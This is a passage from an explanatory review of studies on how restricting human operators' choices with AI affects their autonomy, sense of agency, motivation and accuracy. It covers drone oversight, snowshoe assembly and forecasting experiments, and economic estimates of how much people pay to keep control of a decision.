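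After one round, none of these gaps was statistically significant. People apparently needed some experience of having no choice before it affected their ratings.

The autonomy gaps then widened quickly, and by round five all three were significantly larger than in round one. After that, they did not all keep growing. By round nine, the gap with the two-option group had shrunk by a third since round five, and only the gap with the six-option group was still significantly larger than in round one.

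Meaningfulness fits the researchers' description better. All three gaps were larger at round ten than at round five, and none shrank in between. Compared with round one, the gaps with the four-option and six-option groups were significantly larger at round nine, and all three gaps were significantly larger at round ten.

The round-ten ratings are weak evidence of how the effect changes over time, though, because they followed a crash that nobody could prevent. People with several options had already crashed a number of drones, but for most people with one option this was probably the first crash, and it came after the only action the AI allowed had worked nine times in a row. Their ratings could have dropped as much because the AI disappointed them as because they were growing tired of having no choice. They also felt less responsible for this crash than the other groups did. Without round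 ten, the main evidence for a steadily growing effect is the meaningfulness ratings at round nine.

The written questions may also have contributed. After every decision, participants had to say why the other options were less suitable and whether they would select any of them. This regularly reminded participants with only one button enabled that the other five were unavailable. It may have made them more aware of the restriction than they would be at work, where nobody asks them to explain a choice they didn't make.

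On the other hand, having to explain each decision probably kept people engaged. Faas and colleagues found that participants understood what to base their decisions on and could give reasons for them, such as that the flight couldn't continue because the camera had broken. An overseer who approves actions all day without explaining them could lose interest sooner.

### Do people decide better when they feel freer?

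Among people who had at least two options, those who felt more autonomous were more accurate. Each additional point on the autonomy scale was associated with about five percentage points higher accuracy, after controlling for the number of options and the round. Meaningfulness, motivation and task load were not significantly related to accuracy.

If feeling free made people more accurate, restricting their choices would reduce accuracy insofar as it made them feel less free. Faas and colleagues point out that the result fits research on work design, in which autonomy can contribute to performance.

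But success could at least as plausibly have caused the feeling of autonomy, and the statistics would look the same. In each round, people made their decision and learned whether the drone had survived before they filled in any questionnaire. Someone who had just saved the drone had good reason to agree that they could prevent crashes independently, while someone who had just crashed it might blame the available actions. People who were better at the task might also have felt more in charge of it from the start.

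The comparison between groups doesn't settle whether feeling restricted harms accuracy. The one-option group felt least autonomous and was most accurate, which shows only that a perfect AI can outweigh any such harm. A better test would check whether people's autonomy ratings after round five predict their accuracy in rounds six to nine, controlling for their earlier accuracy. An even better test would change how free people feel without changing their options, for example by describing the same two buttons to one group as the AI's suggestions and to another as the only actions the AI permits.

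Motivation and meaningfulness were related to speed instead. Decisions were about 0.1 seconds slower for each additional point of motivation and about 0.07 seconds slower for each additional point of meaningfulness. Motivated people may have thought harder, or unmotivated people may have wanted to finish quickly. The extra time didn't noticeably improve accuracy, so it's hard to say that motivated people did a better job.

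### From ten minutes to three months

The researchers acknowledge that the task was a simulation in which a crash hurt nobody, and that participants were presumably new to both flying and overseeing drones. They suspect that expert pilots would mind losing options more than professional overseers would, since overseers may be used to stepping in only occasionally. They also stress that their results depend on the AI never removing the right action in the first nine rounds, because people tend to follow even wrong recommendations.

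The short duration is perhaps the most serious limitation. Participants interacted with the system for only about ten minutes, and every video ended in an emergency, whereas a real overseer might watch uneventful flights for hours. Faas and colleagues suggest that motivation, which held up here, could suffer over a longer period because meaningful work is one of the strongest predictors of long-term motivation. They therefore call for longer studies.

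Members of the same group have since run one, although it didn't restrict anyone's options. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor reviewed at least five of its conversations a week and wrote feedback on how it should have behaved.

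The tutors had plenty of autonomy in how they did their reviews and what they aimed for, and few complained about a lack of freedom. They mainly complained that the work was repetitive, that they couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference, and that they had little contact with the students. One tutor said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The researchers used the tutors' feedback to update the assistant only once, so most of it had no visible effect.

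One complaint did concern having too few options. The review form asked for a roughly yes-or-no judgement, and one tutor suggested adding finer choices. Another tutor avoided the problem by passing some decisions to the teaching assistants. The tutors also liked a new filter that let them choose which conversations to look at, and the researchers judged that it made the work more stimulating and gave tutors more control.

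This study had eight participants and no comparison group, so it can't establish cause and effect, but it complements the drone experiment. The tutors had freedom but couldn't see the results of their work, and they doubted that it mattered. In the drone experiment, people given only one option found their work less meaningful than people given a choice did, even though they could see the results. An employer who gives overseers more options might therefore be disappointed if the overseers never learn the results of their decisions.

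People don't always welcome more freedom, either. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops on overseeing an AI that grades students' answers. Participants could choose which answers to check, but uncertainty about who had the right to decide and who was accountable weakened their sense of control. Some wanted to choose when to act but gave up that freedom to keep the division of roles clear.

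### Leaving people some choice

Faas and colleagues conclude from the drone results that designers should leave people at least some choice. They suggest that an AI may be able to remove ineffective actions without making people feel less autonomous, as long as more than one action remains. They also recognise that this could tempt designers to add options that make no practical difference.

The first part of the advice is reasonable, since autonomy dropped most clearly when only one option was left. But the experiment provides only weak evidence that autonomy is the same with two, four and six options. Autonomy ratings were slightly higher with six options than with two, and the experiment was too small to detect a small effect.

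The advice tells designers how to avoid most of the loss of autonomy, but narrowing the choice is only worthwhile if it improves something. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that they detected better performance only when people had no meaningful choice left. Leaving two options protected people's sense of autonomy but lost most of the gain in accuracy.

An AI that makes mistakes would change the comparison, because a two-option set would sometimes lack the correct action. The estimates above allow a rough calculation. At round nine, people picked the correct action 62% of the time from two options and 61% of the time from six. A two-option set would therefore have had to contain the correct action in about 98% of emergencies just to match an unrestricted choice. At round five, when the rates were 70% and 50%, coverage of about 71% would have been enough. (This assumes that people would choose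 in the same way from an AI they had seen make mistakes.)

If the early advantage is real, narrowing the choice would be most useful for people who are new to a task. A designer could start newcomers with two options and add more as they learn. This experiment couldn't test such a design, because each group kept the same number of options throughout.

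## What restriction does to the sense of control

The drone experiment asked people how freely they could decide, but it didn't measure whether they felt that they, rather than the AI, had saved the drone. Researchers often treat these two experiences as one. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction from 1990 to 2022. The papers often used "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably, and few defined either word. Fifty-seven didn't make clear why autonomy or agency was worth having.

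### Autonomy, agency and control

*Perceived control* is a person's belief that they can bring about the result they want. It differs from autonomy, the feeling of being free to decide, and from the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused the effect. Someone who has six buttons to choose from but doesn't know which one will save the drone has plenty of autonomy. They also have a sense of agency, because they know they caused the drone to climb when it does. But they have little control, since they can't count on saving it. Someone with a single button that always works has little autonomy but a lot of control.

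Questionnaires tend to blur these differences. Vernhout and colleagues asked people how much freedom of choice they felt they had, how much control they had over the decision, how restricted their autonomy was, and how responsible they would feel if they failed. They averaged the four answers into one score for "experienced agency". The answers correlated strongly, which supports using a single score, but every scenario in the study changed all four in the same way, by letting an institution decide. Giving people a single button that always works might make the answers diverge. The score is also closer to perceived autonomy than to the sense of having caused something.

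Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, measured the sense of agency with one question about how much in control people felt. If another study measures agency differently, a loss of "agency" may not mean the same thing in both.

### Judging the time between an act and its effect

Psychologists also separate two levels of agency. The *judgement of agency* is a considered answer to the question "Did I cause that?" The *feeling of agency* is a background experience that people mostly notice when something goes wrong. Researchers measure the judgement with rating scales and the feeling mainly through *intentional binding* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026, *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*). In intentional binding, a deliberate act and its clear effect seem closer together in time than they were.

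One way to measure binding is the *Libet clock*. A person watches a hand sweep quickly around a dial, presses a key whenever they like, and hears a tone a moment later. They then report where the hand was when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. Suppose the tone comes 250 milliseconds after the key press, and the person places the press 15 milliseconds too late and the tone 45 milliseconds too early. The gap seems to last 190 milliseconds, so the binding is 60 milliseconds:

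binding = real interval − perceived interval.

The other way is to ask people to directly estimate the gap between the two events. This doesn't show which event seemed to shift in time, but it is quicker and suits complicated tasks better, because people don't have to watch a clock.

Binding is attractive as a measure because few participants would know which answer makes them look in control. However, it doesn't require a choice between actions. *The Role of Intentional Strength in Shaping the Sense of Agency* points out that the original experiment found strong binding even though participants had only one key to press. Intending an action and choosing when to do it may be enough to produce binding. A person could therefore show binding when clicking the only active button on a screen.

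Binding and ratings can also give different results. Didion and colleagues had people give a command to a computer, which then acted on it and produced an outcome. Binding suggested that people felt agency over the computer's first response but not over the final outcome. Yet they judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their command had been specific. Clicking "fly higher" also gives a computer a command, so someone at the drone screen might feel little agency over the drone's escape and still take credit for it when asked.

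It is also unclear what binding predicts. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) used a questionnaire and noted recent doubts about whether results from implicit measures such as binding predict outcomes for users. Weaker binding might mean only that a person sees a looser causal link between two events. A designer deciding how many options to leave open would learn little from a change of a few milliseconds in binding unless ratings or behaviour also changed.

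### From one key to seven

Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, used the Libet clock to test whether the number of options affects the sense of agency. Participants had one, three or seven buttons to choose from, pressed one, and then heard a tone. Binding was strongest with seven buttons and weakest with one. According to *Social Agency as a continuum*, the experiment kept the outcome and its timing the same, which isolates the effect of choice, but it included no rating of agency.

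Barlas and Kopp (2018), in *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, measured intentional binding and people's ratings of control. They varied how many arrow keys were available, from one to four, and whether the arrow that then appeared on the screen pointed the same way as the key. The two factors independently affected binding, and they also affected the ratings of control.

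Binding weakened when the number of options dropped from seven to three, whereas autonomy ratings in the drone experiment fell clearly only when one option was left. The two measures may be sensitive to different things, but the tasks also differed. In the binding task, none of the seven buttons was a mistake, so having more of them gave people freedom at no risk. Restriction is meant for situations where most of the extra options are wrong.

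### Autopilots and balloons

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, studied automation in a flight simulator. When a plane was on course to conflict with another, participants had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to carry it out. They then received feedback on whether they had avoided the conflict. The four levels of automation differed in how much of this procedure the computer took over. Participants estimated the time between the button press and the feedback.

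*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* recounts a study by Berberian and colleagues in which the gap between an action and its result seemed longer to people the more the computer did. Binding, the perceived shortening of this gap, was also related to people's explicit judgements of agency in the task, which makes the result more convincing than binding alone would. The study isn't direct evidence about restricting options, because the automation took over steps of the work instead of shortening a list of choices.

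Chen and Zhang tested whether a loss of agency changes what people decide. Participants earned money for each pump of an on-screen balloon but lost that balloon's earnings if it burst. In the first experiment, 55 students stopped after about 17 pumps when they pumped by hand and about 15 when the computer pumped for them (counting only balloons that didn't burst). Each balloon burst at a random point between the 2nd and 45th pump. If all these points were equally likely, stopping at 22 or 23 would have earned the most, so the students were too cautious by hand and even more so with the computer. They may have stopped earlier with the computer because they had to interrupt a process that was already running.

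In the second experiment, the computer did the pumping in every condition, and only the start differed:

| Automation | How inflation started |
|---|---|
| None | The person pressed any key at any time |
| Low | The computer named the key, and the person chose when to press it |
| Medium | The computer named the key and gave the person two seconds to press it |
| High | The balloon began to inflate without the person |

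Participants always decided when to stop, which was the only decision that affected their earnings. Even so, they rated their agency lower and took less risk when the start was more automated. The ratings statistically accounted for the whole effect of automation on risk-taking. Chen and Zhang manipulated the automation but only measured the sense of agency, so the link between agency and risk-taking is a correlation.

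Their third experiment added a decision aid and varied how often it failed to give a warning. People felt more agency with the more reliable aid. Chen and Zhang cite an earlier study that found the opposite, which its researchers attributed to people engaging more with an unreliable system. So if an AI removes the right option less often, people might feel either more or less in control.

### Deciding what, when and how

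The study by Vernhout and colleagues compares different kinds of restriction most directly. In it, 150 people recruited online imagined everyday situations, such as planning a holiday or improving their health. In each situation, either the participant or an institution made each of three decisions: what to do, when to do it and how to do it. Participants saw all eight combinations. A second experiment repeated three of the five situations with 95 participants, mainly Utrecht University students. The table shows how many points people's experienced agency fell, on a seven-point scale, when the institution made each decision.

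| Decision the institution makes | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What to do | 1.93 | 1.95 |
| How to do it | 1.61 | 1.56 |
| When to do it | 1.37 | 1.20 |

The effects of losing each decision roughly added up, and the interactions between them were small by comparison. Someone who lost all three decisions in the first experiment rated their agency almost five points lower, out of a possible six. People differed in which losses they minded more, and a few in the first experiment minded losing the "when" most.

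Timing also mattered least in a study by Zanatto and others, which Chen and Zhang summarise. People's sense of agency fell significantly when machines took over what they did or whether they did it, but not when machines took over the timing.

In the second experiment, Vernhout and colleagues told about half the participants that they would be completely free to enjoy themselves once they had reached the goal. The message made almost no difference to how much the restrictions bothered them. The researchers didn't check whether participants had taken it in, but the result gives little support to the idea that a good outcome makes up for having no say.

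The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to AI. The scenarios were imaginary and involved no AI, and participants rated their freedom while looking at a diagram of who was in charge. They also saw every combination, which invites comparison. In the drone experiment, where each person saw only one version of a real task, going from six options to one lowered autonomy by about 0.8 points. The scenarios also transferred each decision completely, so they can't show how much autonomy people lose when a choice is narrowed but some of it is left open.

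It also isn't obvious whether an AI restricts the "what" or the "how" of a decision. Vernhout and colleagues use "what" to mean the goal. Greying out "fly left" limits what the operator can do, but every operator had the same goal, to save the drone, and might experience the grey buttons as a limit on how to reach it.

The ranking still suggests a way to soften restriction. Vernhout and colleagues propose that an institution that takes away one decision could give people more freedom in another. A city that bans private cars from its centre, for example, could stress that visitors can come at any hour and do whatever they like there. A hospital system that narrows the choice of drugs could let the doctor decide when to start treatment and how to monitor it. Nobody seems to have tested this with an AI.

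### Who does the restricting

People may mind a restriction less if they impose it themselves. Yang and colleagues described four household robots to 21 people and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how much agency they would feel with each. Ratings were highest for a robot that the person steered. They were about 0.9 points lower for a robot that acted alone after learning from the person's demonstrations, about 1.9 points lower for one that acted alone on its manufacturer's program, and about 2.0 points lower for one steered by a professional operator. The involvement of an outsider therefore affected ratings more than whether the robot acted by itself.

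This was a small survey about imagined robots, but it raises a possibility that the option-set experiments haven't explored. In all of those experiments, researchers or their algorithms decided which options to remove. A doctor who had set the rules for removing drugs from the list might see the shorter list as their own work, even if it were identical to one a software company had imposed.

### The long-run argument against restriction

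The argument that restriction will eventually undermine its own accuracy has three steps:

1. Restriction lowers perceived autonomy.
2. Lower autonomy makes work less meaningful and less motivating.
3. Less motivated people perform worse.

The argument draws on two bodies of research. According to *self-determination theory*, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, people have three basic psychological needs: competence (feeling able to do things well), relatedness (feeling connected to others) and autonomy. Work that meets these needs produces better kinds of motivation. The better kinds are *intrinsic* motivation, doing something because it is enjoyable, and *identified* motivation, doing it because it seems worthwhile. *External* motivation, which depends on reward or punishment, and *amotivation*, the absence of motivation, rank below them.

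In this theory, autonomy means that people endorse what they are doing and find it consistent with their values, rather than that they have many options. A pilot who wants the aircraft to block dangerous manoeuvres may lose options without losing much autonomy. The first step of the argument therefore depends partly on whether people accept the reasons for the restriction, and the experiments on option sets didn't vary this.

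*Work-design theory* looks at which features of a job help people do it well and stay healthy. In its best-known model, developed by Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham in the 1970s, autonomy mainly makes people feel responsible for their results. Meaning comes from other features, such as using a variety of skills, completing a whole piece of work and doing something that matters to others. So in this model, losing autonomy doesn't necessarily make work less meaningful. A more recent approach weighs the demands of a job against the resources that help people cope with them. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the nature and quality of jobs*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, applies this approach to AI and finds that the effects tend to be worse when AI prescribes what workers do than when it supports them.

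### Snowshoes with and without a say

The drone study and the scenarios of Vernhout and colleagues support the first step. So does a third experiment, also relevant to the later steps, which took place on a mock assembly line in Aix-en-Provence, France. The 102 participants, all students, each played the last of four workers assembling snowshoes. They had to check 30 snowshoes each, six of them faulty, and finish assembling the good ones. Some worked without AI. Others decided for themselves after a simulated AI suggested whether there was a fault. The rest had to carry out the AI's decisions.

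The experiment therefore compared ordinary advice with full automation, with no condition in between that offered a set of options. Participants then checked a second batch of 30. *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues, 2024) treats the first batch as training and reports what happened when the AI was removed for the second. Passalacqua's doctoral thesis, *Exploring Psychosocial, Cognitive, and Behavioural Factors in Supply Chain Operations* (2024), reports on people who kept the same kind of help for both batches.

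Both works report that the groups felt different levels of autonomy during the first batch, but they give conflicting results about which groups differed, even though they appear to use the same data. The table gives the test statistics, where a positive number means the first group named felt more autonomy.

| Comparison | *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests, against AI decides | 2.67 (significant) | 1.72 (not significant) |
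| No AI, against AI decides | 1.72 (not significant) | 2.70 (significant) |
| AI suggests, against no AI | 0.97 (not significant) | −0.98 (not significant) |

The numbers match almost exactly if the labels "no AI" and "AI suggests" are swapped, so the labels are probably wrong in one version. The thesis also gives average ratings for the people who did both batches under the same condition. On a five-point scale, these were 4.22 without AI, 3.33 with suggestions and 3.36 when the AI decided. The averages cover only about ten people per group, but they fit the thesis's version, in which the right to overrule the AI did not significantly protect people's sense of autonomy.

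### From autonomy to meaning and motivation

In both works, identified motivation was higher when the AI suggested decisions than when it made them, and the thesis reports a similar, borderline result for meaning (*p* = .05). The other three kinds of motivation didn't differ between the groups. *Safeguarding worker psychosocial well-being in the age of AI* (Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the thesis study, concludes that there seems to be a "critical boundary" beyond which automating decisions harms people's experience of work. It recommends systems whose suggestions workers confirm or override.

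Roughly 30 people kept the same kind of help in the second batch. Among them, autonomy, meaning and motivation no longer differed significantly between the groups, although a sample that small could reveal only large differences. When the AI decided, people found the work less meaningful than in the first batch, and their identified motivation fell too. But intrinsic motivation fell among people without AI, who made every decision themselves, so checking snowshoes may become dull with or without autonomy.

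These experiments changed what the AI did, which affected more than autonomy. When the AI decided, people also had less to do and less need to think, which could make work feel pointless even to someone who didn't mind the loss of freedom. The experiments are therefore evidence that taking over people's decisions can make work less meaningful, but it is only an inference that lower autonomy is the reason. In the drone experiment, meaning fell while motivation didn't change significantly, which suggests that one can change without the other.

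De Vreede, Raghavan and de Vreede (2021), in *Design Foundations for AI Assisted Decision-Making*, had a larger group of 423 students solve a logic puzzle with a simulated chatbot. Students who felt more autonomous also tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of 0.40) and more engaged (0.36). Each student gave all of these ratings for the same session, so a student who enjoyed the puzzle may have rated everything more highly.

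### From motivation to performance

De Vreede and colleagues also report that greater perceived autonomy went with lower accuracy. If so, constant AI support might improve decisions by reducing autonomy, which would count against the long-run argument. In the puzzle, students had to work out the roles and working hours of four employees. The chatbot let some students choose what kind of further information they wanted and gave the others all the information automatically. Everyone received the same facts, and the chatbot never removed a possible answer.

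The accuracy result comes from a statistical model of how the students' ratings relate to one another and to their scores, not from comparing these two groups. The model gives a path of −0.159 from perceived autonomy to accuracy, but the plain correlation between the two is 0.03, which is close to zero. Accuracy was also related to how competent students felt, but adjusting for that would only reduce the 0.03 to about 0.02. The negative figure must therefore depend on other parts of the model.

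The direction of the chatbot's effect on autonomy is also unclear. The reported difference between the two groups has a negative sign for autonomy but a positive one for relatedness. If de Vreede and colleagues calculated both in the same way, students who received everything automatically felt more autonomous. The paper doesn't explain the negative sign, so it is poor evidence that always-on support lowers autonomy, and it doesn't show that lower autonomy makes people more accurate.

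The usual evidence that motivation improves performance comes from workplace research. *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* cites a 2021 review by Van den Broeck and others, in which identified motivation (seeing the work as worthwhile) was the strongest predictor of performance at work. This doesn't establish that motivation improves performance, since people may also find their work more worthwhile because they are good at it.

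On the assembly line, people whose AI made the decisions had the lowest identified motivation but performed best as long as the AI worked, since motivation can improve little when the decisions are already correct. They were the fastest and most accurate group in the first batch. Among people who kept the same help for both batches, those whose AI decided took about 40% less time over the first batch than those without AI. In the second batch, they were still faster and more accurate than those without AI, and did not differ significantly from those who received suggestions.

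The result changed in the second batch, when people worked without the AI. Those whose AI had decided for them during training were worse at finding faults than those who had trained with suggestions (*p* = .022). They also did worse than people who had trained without AI, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = .052). The comparison involved only about 30 people, and the two AIs differed in accuracy as well as in who decided. The AI that decided was always right, while the one that made suggestions missed one of the six faults, and people knew it was imperfect. The people who received suggestions therefore had good reason to inspect each snowshoe themselves, and so got more practice.

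Practice may explain the result better than motivation does. Someone who never decides whether a snowshoe is faulty doesn't learn to recognise a fault, however motivated they are. *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* connects the finding to research on automation that Onnasch and others reviewed in 2014. More automation improves performance while the system works and worsens it when the system fails, especially once the machine makes the decisions. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions a proposal that losing the sense of agency is one cause of this drop in performance, but lack of practice could cause the drop even if the sense of agency were intact.

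This fits a different long-run argument, familiar from aviation regulation, that people who are not allowed to decide lose the ability to do so or never gain it. The argument doesn't depend on how they feel, but it matters only if they will sometimes have to manage without the AI. It also calls for a different remedy, because giving workers more say over their schedules might restore their motivation but wouldn't teach them to spot a broken snowshoe.

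No study has tested either argument for long. The scenarios took people half an hour or less, the balloon sessions up to 30 minutes, and the puzzle and snowshoe experiments one session each. To test both arguments, an employer could randomly assign staff to receive either one option or several for half a year and track their autonomy, motivation and accuracy throughout. Regular sessions without the AI would show whether their skills were fading, even if they stayed motivated.

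The snowshoe result is also relevant to the idea of starting new drone operators with two options and adding more as they learn. Beginners need at least two options to have a decision to practise. But if they only ever compare the AI's two best options, they may not learn to recognise when a third would be right.

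## How much accuracy people will give up to keep a choice

Ratings show that people feel less free when a system decides for them, but not how much this matters to them. We can't convert half a point on an autonomy scale into a number of crashed drones. Economists instead let people choose between making a decision themselves and handing it to a person or system that would probably do better. What people give up by keeping the decision indicates how much they value having it.

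### Putting a price on control

The *control premium* is the amount of expected money or accuracy that a person forgoes to keep a decision. Suppose someone earns £10 for each right answer and is right 60% of the time, so deciding is worth £6 on average. They can also let an algorithm decide, at no charge. If they cared only about money, they would do so whenever the algorithm was right more than 60% of the time. Suppose they hold out until it is right 72% of the time, when delegating is worth £7.20. At that point they are indifferent between the two, and

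control premium = value of delegating − value of deciding = £7.20 − £6 = £1.20,

or 12 percentage points of accuracy.

Some of this sacrifice may come from people overestimating their own ability. If they believe they are right 65% of the time, they think they are giving up only 70p. To separate a preference for control from overconfidence, a researcher has to ask people how often they think they are right.

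The premium is the most accuracy a person would give up to keep the choice, and they may lose less in practice. This person loses ten percentage points of accuracy if the algorithm is right 70% of the time, but nothing if it is right 90% of the time, because then they delegate the decision to it.

### Quiz bets, projects and shapes

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, asked people to bet either that they would answer one quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one correctly. Based on their own estimates of the chances, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had wanted only to maximize their expected earnings. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

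In a working-paper version with the same title (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012), a winning bet paid $20, and the average premium for control was between $0.62 and $1.19, equivalent to three to six percentage points in the chance of winning. By the more cautious of two estimates, 45 of the 69 people whose choices followed a consistent rule paid nothing, 18 paid to keep control, and six paid to avoid it. People also bet on themselves less often when the screen showed their own estimates of the chances (59.9%) than when it showed the questions instead (64.9%). The published figure of 64.9% matches the group shown the questions, so it probably describes people who had no reminder of what control was costing them.

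In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) studied a decision that affected two people. One of them, the principal, could choose a project and how much costly effort to put into it, or delegate both choices to the other, the agent. More effort made success more likely. The principal stated the lowest effort from the agent at which they would delegate. At that level, they were indifferent between delegating and keeping control, and each option amounted to a gamble. Later, the principals valued the same gambles without being told where they came from. They valued the gambles from delegating 16.7% more, on average, than the gambles from keeping control. To keep a decision, they were willing to accept a gamble worth £100 to them over one worth about £117.

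*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) reports an experiment in which fifty participants chose between pairs of coloured shapes, first alone and then with the option of letting an algorithm choose. The screen showed the algorithm's success rate and its fee, which changed every time. A correct choice earned £10 in one part of the experiment and avoided a £10 loss in the other. No rule connected the shapes to the outcomes, so people could only guess, and a guess earned £5 on average in the part where they could win money.

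Delegating was the better choice half the time, but people did it less than 30% of the time. They kept the decision in almost half of the cases where they should have delegated, and made the opposite mistake in only about 5%. On average, they were indifferent between delegating and deciding themselves when the algorithm was worth £8.15. That is like refusing a free algorithm that is right up to 81% of the time to make their own guess, which is right 50% of the time.

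| Experiment | What people kept | Average premium |
|---|---|---|
| Owens and colleagues | A bet on their own answer, not a partner's | 8–15% of expected earnings |
| Bartling and colleagues | The choice of project and effort | 16.7% of the value of the gamble they kept |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, gains | A guess between two shapes | £2.50 of a £10 prize |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, losses | The same | £3.53 of a £10 loss |

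The last two figures are corrected for overconfidence and would otherwise be £3.15 and £4.18. People actually lost less, about 70p per decision, because many of the offers were good enough to accept or bad enough to refuse.

The figure for losses is uncertain because individual estimates vary so much that some must lie outside the range of offers participants saw. The statistical model was therefore extrapolating, probably for people who hardly ever delegated. The paper also describes the fee inconsistently, once as payable only when the algorithm was right and once as a fixed deduction. If people paid only when the algorithm was right, the algorithms were worth more than the researchers calculated, and the true premium was larger.

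### Control against profit, and against a better date

*Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) tested whether the value of control depends on what the decision is about. In three experiments, participants compared an algorithm with a human expert and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The algorithm and the expert each either had the final say or only gave advice, and each offered either a high or a low benefit. Each participant saw one of the 16 possible combinations.

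In the first experiment, people imagined investing part of their income, with an expected return of 3% or 21%. The second used the same returns but gave people £1 to invest. In the third, people imagined a dating service that picked a match with 75% or 95% accuracy. The table shows *η²*, the share of the variation in people's ratings that each factor accounts for. The first number in each pair is for the algorithm's offer and the second for the expert's.

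| Experiment | Participants | Benefit | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 211 | 0.255, 0.201 | 0.014, 0.020 |
| Real £1 investment | 210 | 0.248, 0.214 | 0.005, 0.000 |
| Imagined date | 210 | 0.101, 0.075 | 0.148, 0.133 |

(The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but these samples add up to 631.)

Having the final say mattered little for investments, and with real money its effect was not statistically significant. For dates, it mattered more than accuracy. For investments, raising the algorithm's return from 3% to 21% moved average preference ratings 2.4 points towards it, while giving the user the final say moved them 0.5 points. If the effects are proportional, the final say was worth roughly four percentage points of return. In the dating experiment, 20 points of accuracy moved the ratings 1.3 points and the final say moved them 1.7, so on the same assumption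 the final say was worth roughly 26 points of accuracy.

But a veto is also more useful in dating than in investing. People know things about their own taste that no matchmaker does, so turning down a match can spare them a bad date. An investor has little reason to turn down an expected profit. The difference between the experiments may therefore reflect how useful a veto is rather than how much people enjoy having one.

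### Adjusting a forecast by two percentiles

The trades described so far are all or nothing. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports earlier experiments that come closer to testing an option set. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks, from 1 to 100, on a maths test and earned more for smaller errors. They could rely on their own forecasts or commit to using a statistical model's. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

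Some participants who chose the model had to accept its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within a limit. With a limit of two percentiles and a forecast of 60, for example, they could submit anything from 58 to 62. If *m(x)* is the model's forecast and *k* is the limit, the option set is

*C(x)* = {*y* : |*y* − *m(x)*| ≤ *k*}.

This design strictly restricts people to choices near a recommendation, much like the margin in the wildfire game, except that people could decline the whole system in advance. Their adjustments can change the model's average error by at most *k* percentiles, so a limit of two could at best reduce an error of 17.5 to 15.5.

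In the first experiment, with 288 people in a university laboratory, 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts and 76% did when they could adjust each one by up to ten percentiles. When they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts completely, 73% chose it. The second experiment tested tighter limits on 816 people online:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
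|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Having some control mattered a great deal, and having more of it made no detectable difference. People didn't even use all the room they had. (Whether it is fair to win people over with an adjustment that can hardly change the result is a separate question.)

The third experiment, with 818 people, measured satisfaction. Participants first made ten forecasts by a method the researchers assigned. Those who had to accept the model's forecasts were less satisfied with the process than those who could adjust them. People who could adjust them by at most ten percentiles were about as satisfied as people who could adjust them without limit. Participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust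 the model's forecasts, 30% chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to accept its forecasts. However, this last group had made no forecasts of their own, so they hadn't seen how badly they would do.

### Where the accuracy came from

In the first two experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors than people who couldn't, because more of them used it. The adjustments themselves didn't help much. In the second round of the third experiment, average errors were 17.9 percentiles for people who adjusted within the ten-percentile limit, 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. The small difference between the first two was not statistically significant. (People had picked their own methods, so the groups may also have differed in skill.)

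Combining these errors with the uptake in the second experiment gives an estimate of the average error under each rule. If 47% of people use an unchangeable model and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5, or about 21.5 percentiles. If a ten-percentile limit on adjustments raises uptake to 71%, the error falls to about 19.8. If people could adjust freely and uptake was still 71%, the error would be 21.5 again, because the extra error from large adjustments would cancel out the gain from higher uptake. If an employer required everyone to use the model unchanged, the error would be 18.2.

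In these experiments, leaving people some control improves accuracy only if they could otherwise refuse the algorithm. The drone operators and wildfire players could not refuse. For a system that people have to use, the experiments support a small set of options because people are more satisfied with it, not because it is more accurate.

Later studies agree more about uptake than about accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues replicated the basic result with a different forecasting task. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* cites a 2023 study by Westphal and others in which people trusted and followed an AI's recommendations more when they could adjust them. But *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), an online experiment with 292 people, found that human involvement increased the uptake of automated decisions and reduced their accuracy. Accuracy could easily fall where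 people would have accepted the algorithm anyway or where nothing limits their adjustments.

### What are people paying for?

A premium shows that people gave something up, but they may have had reasons other than a love of control.

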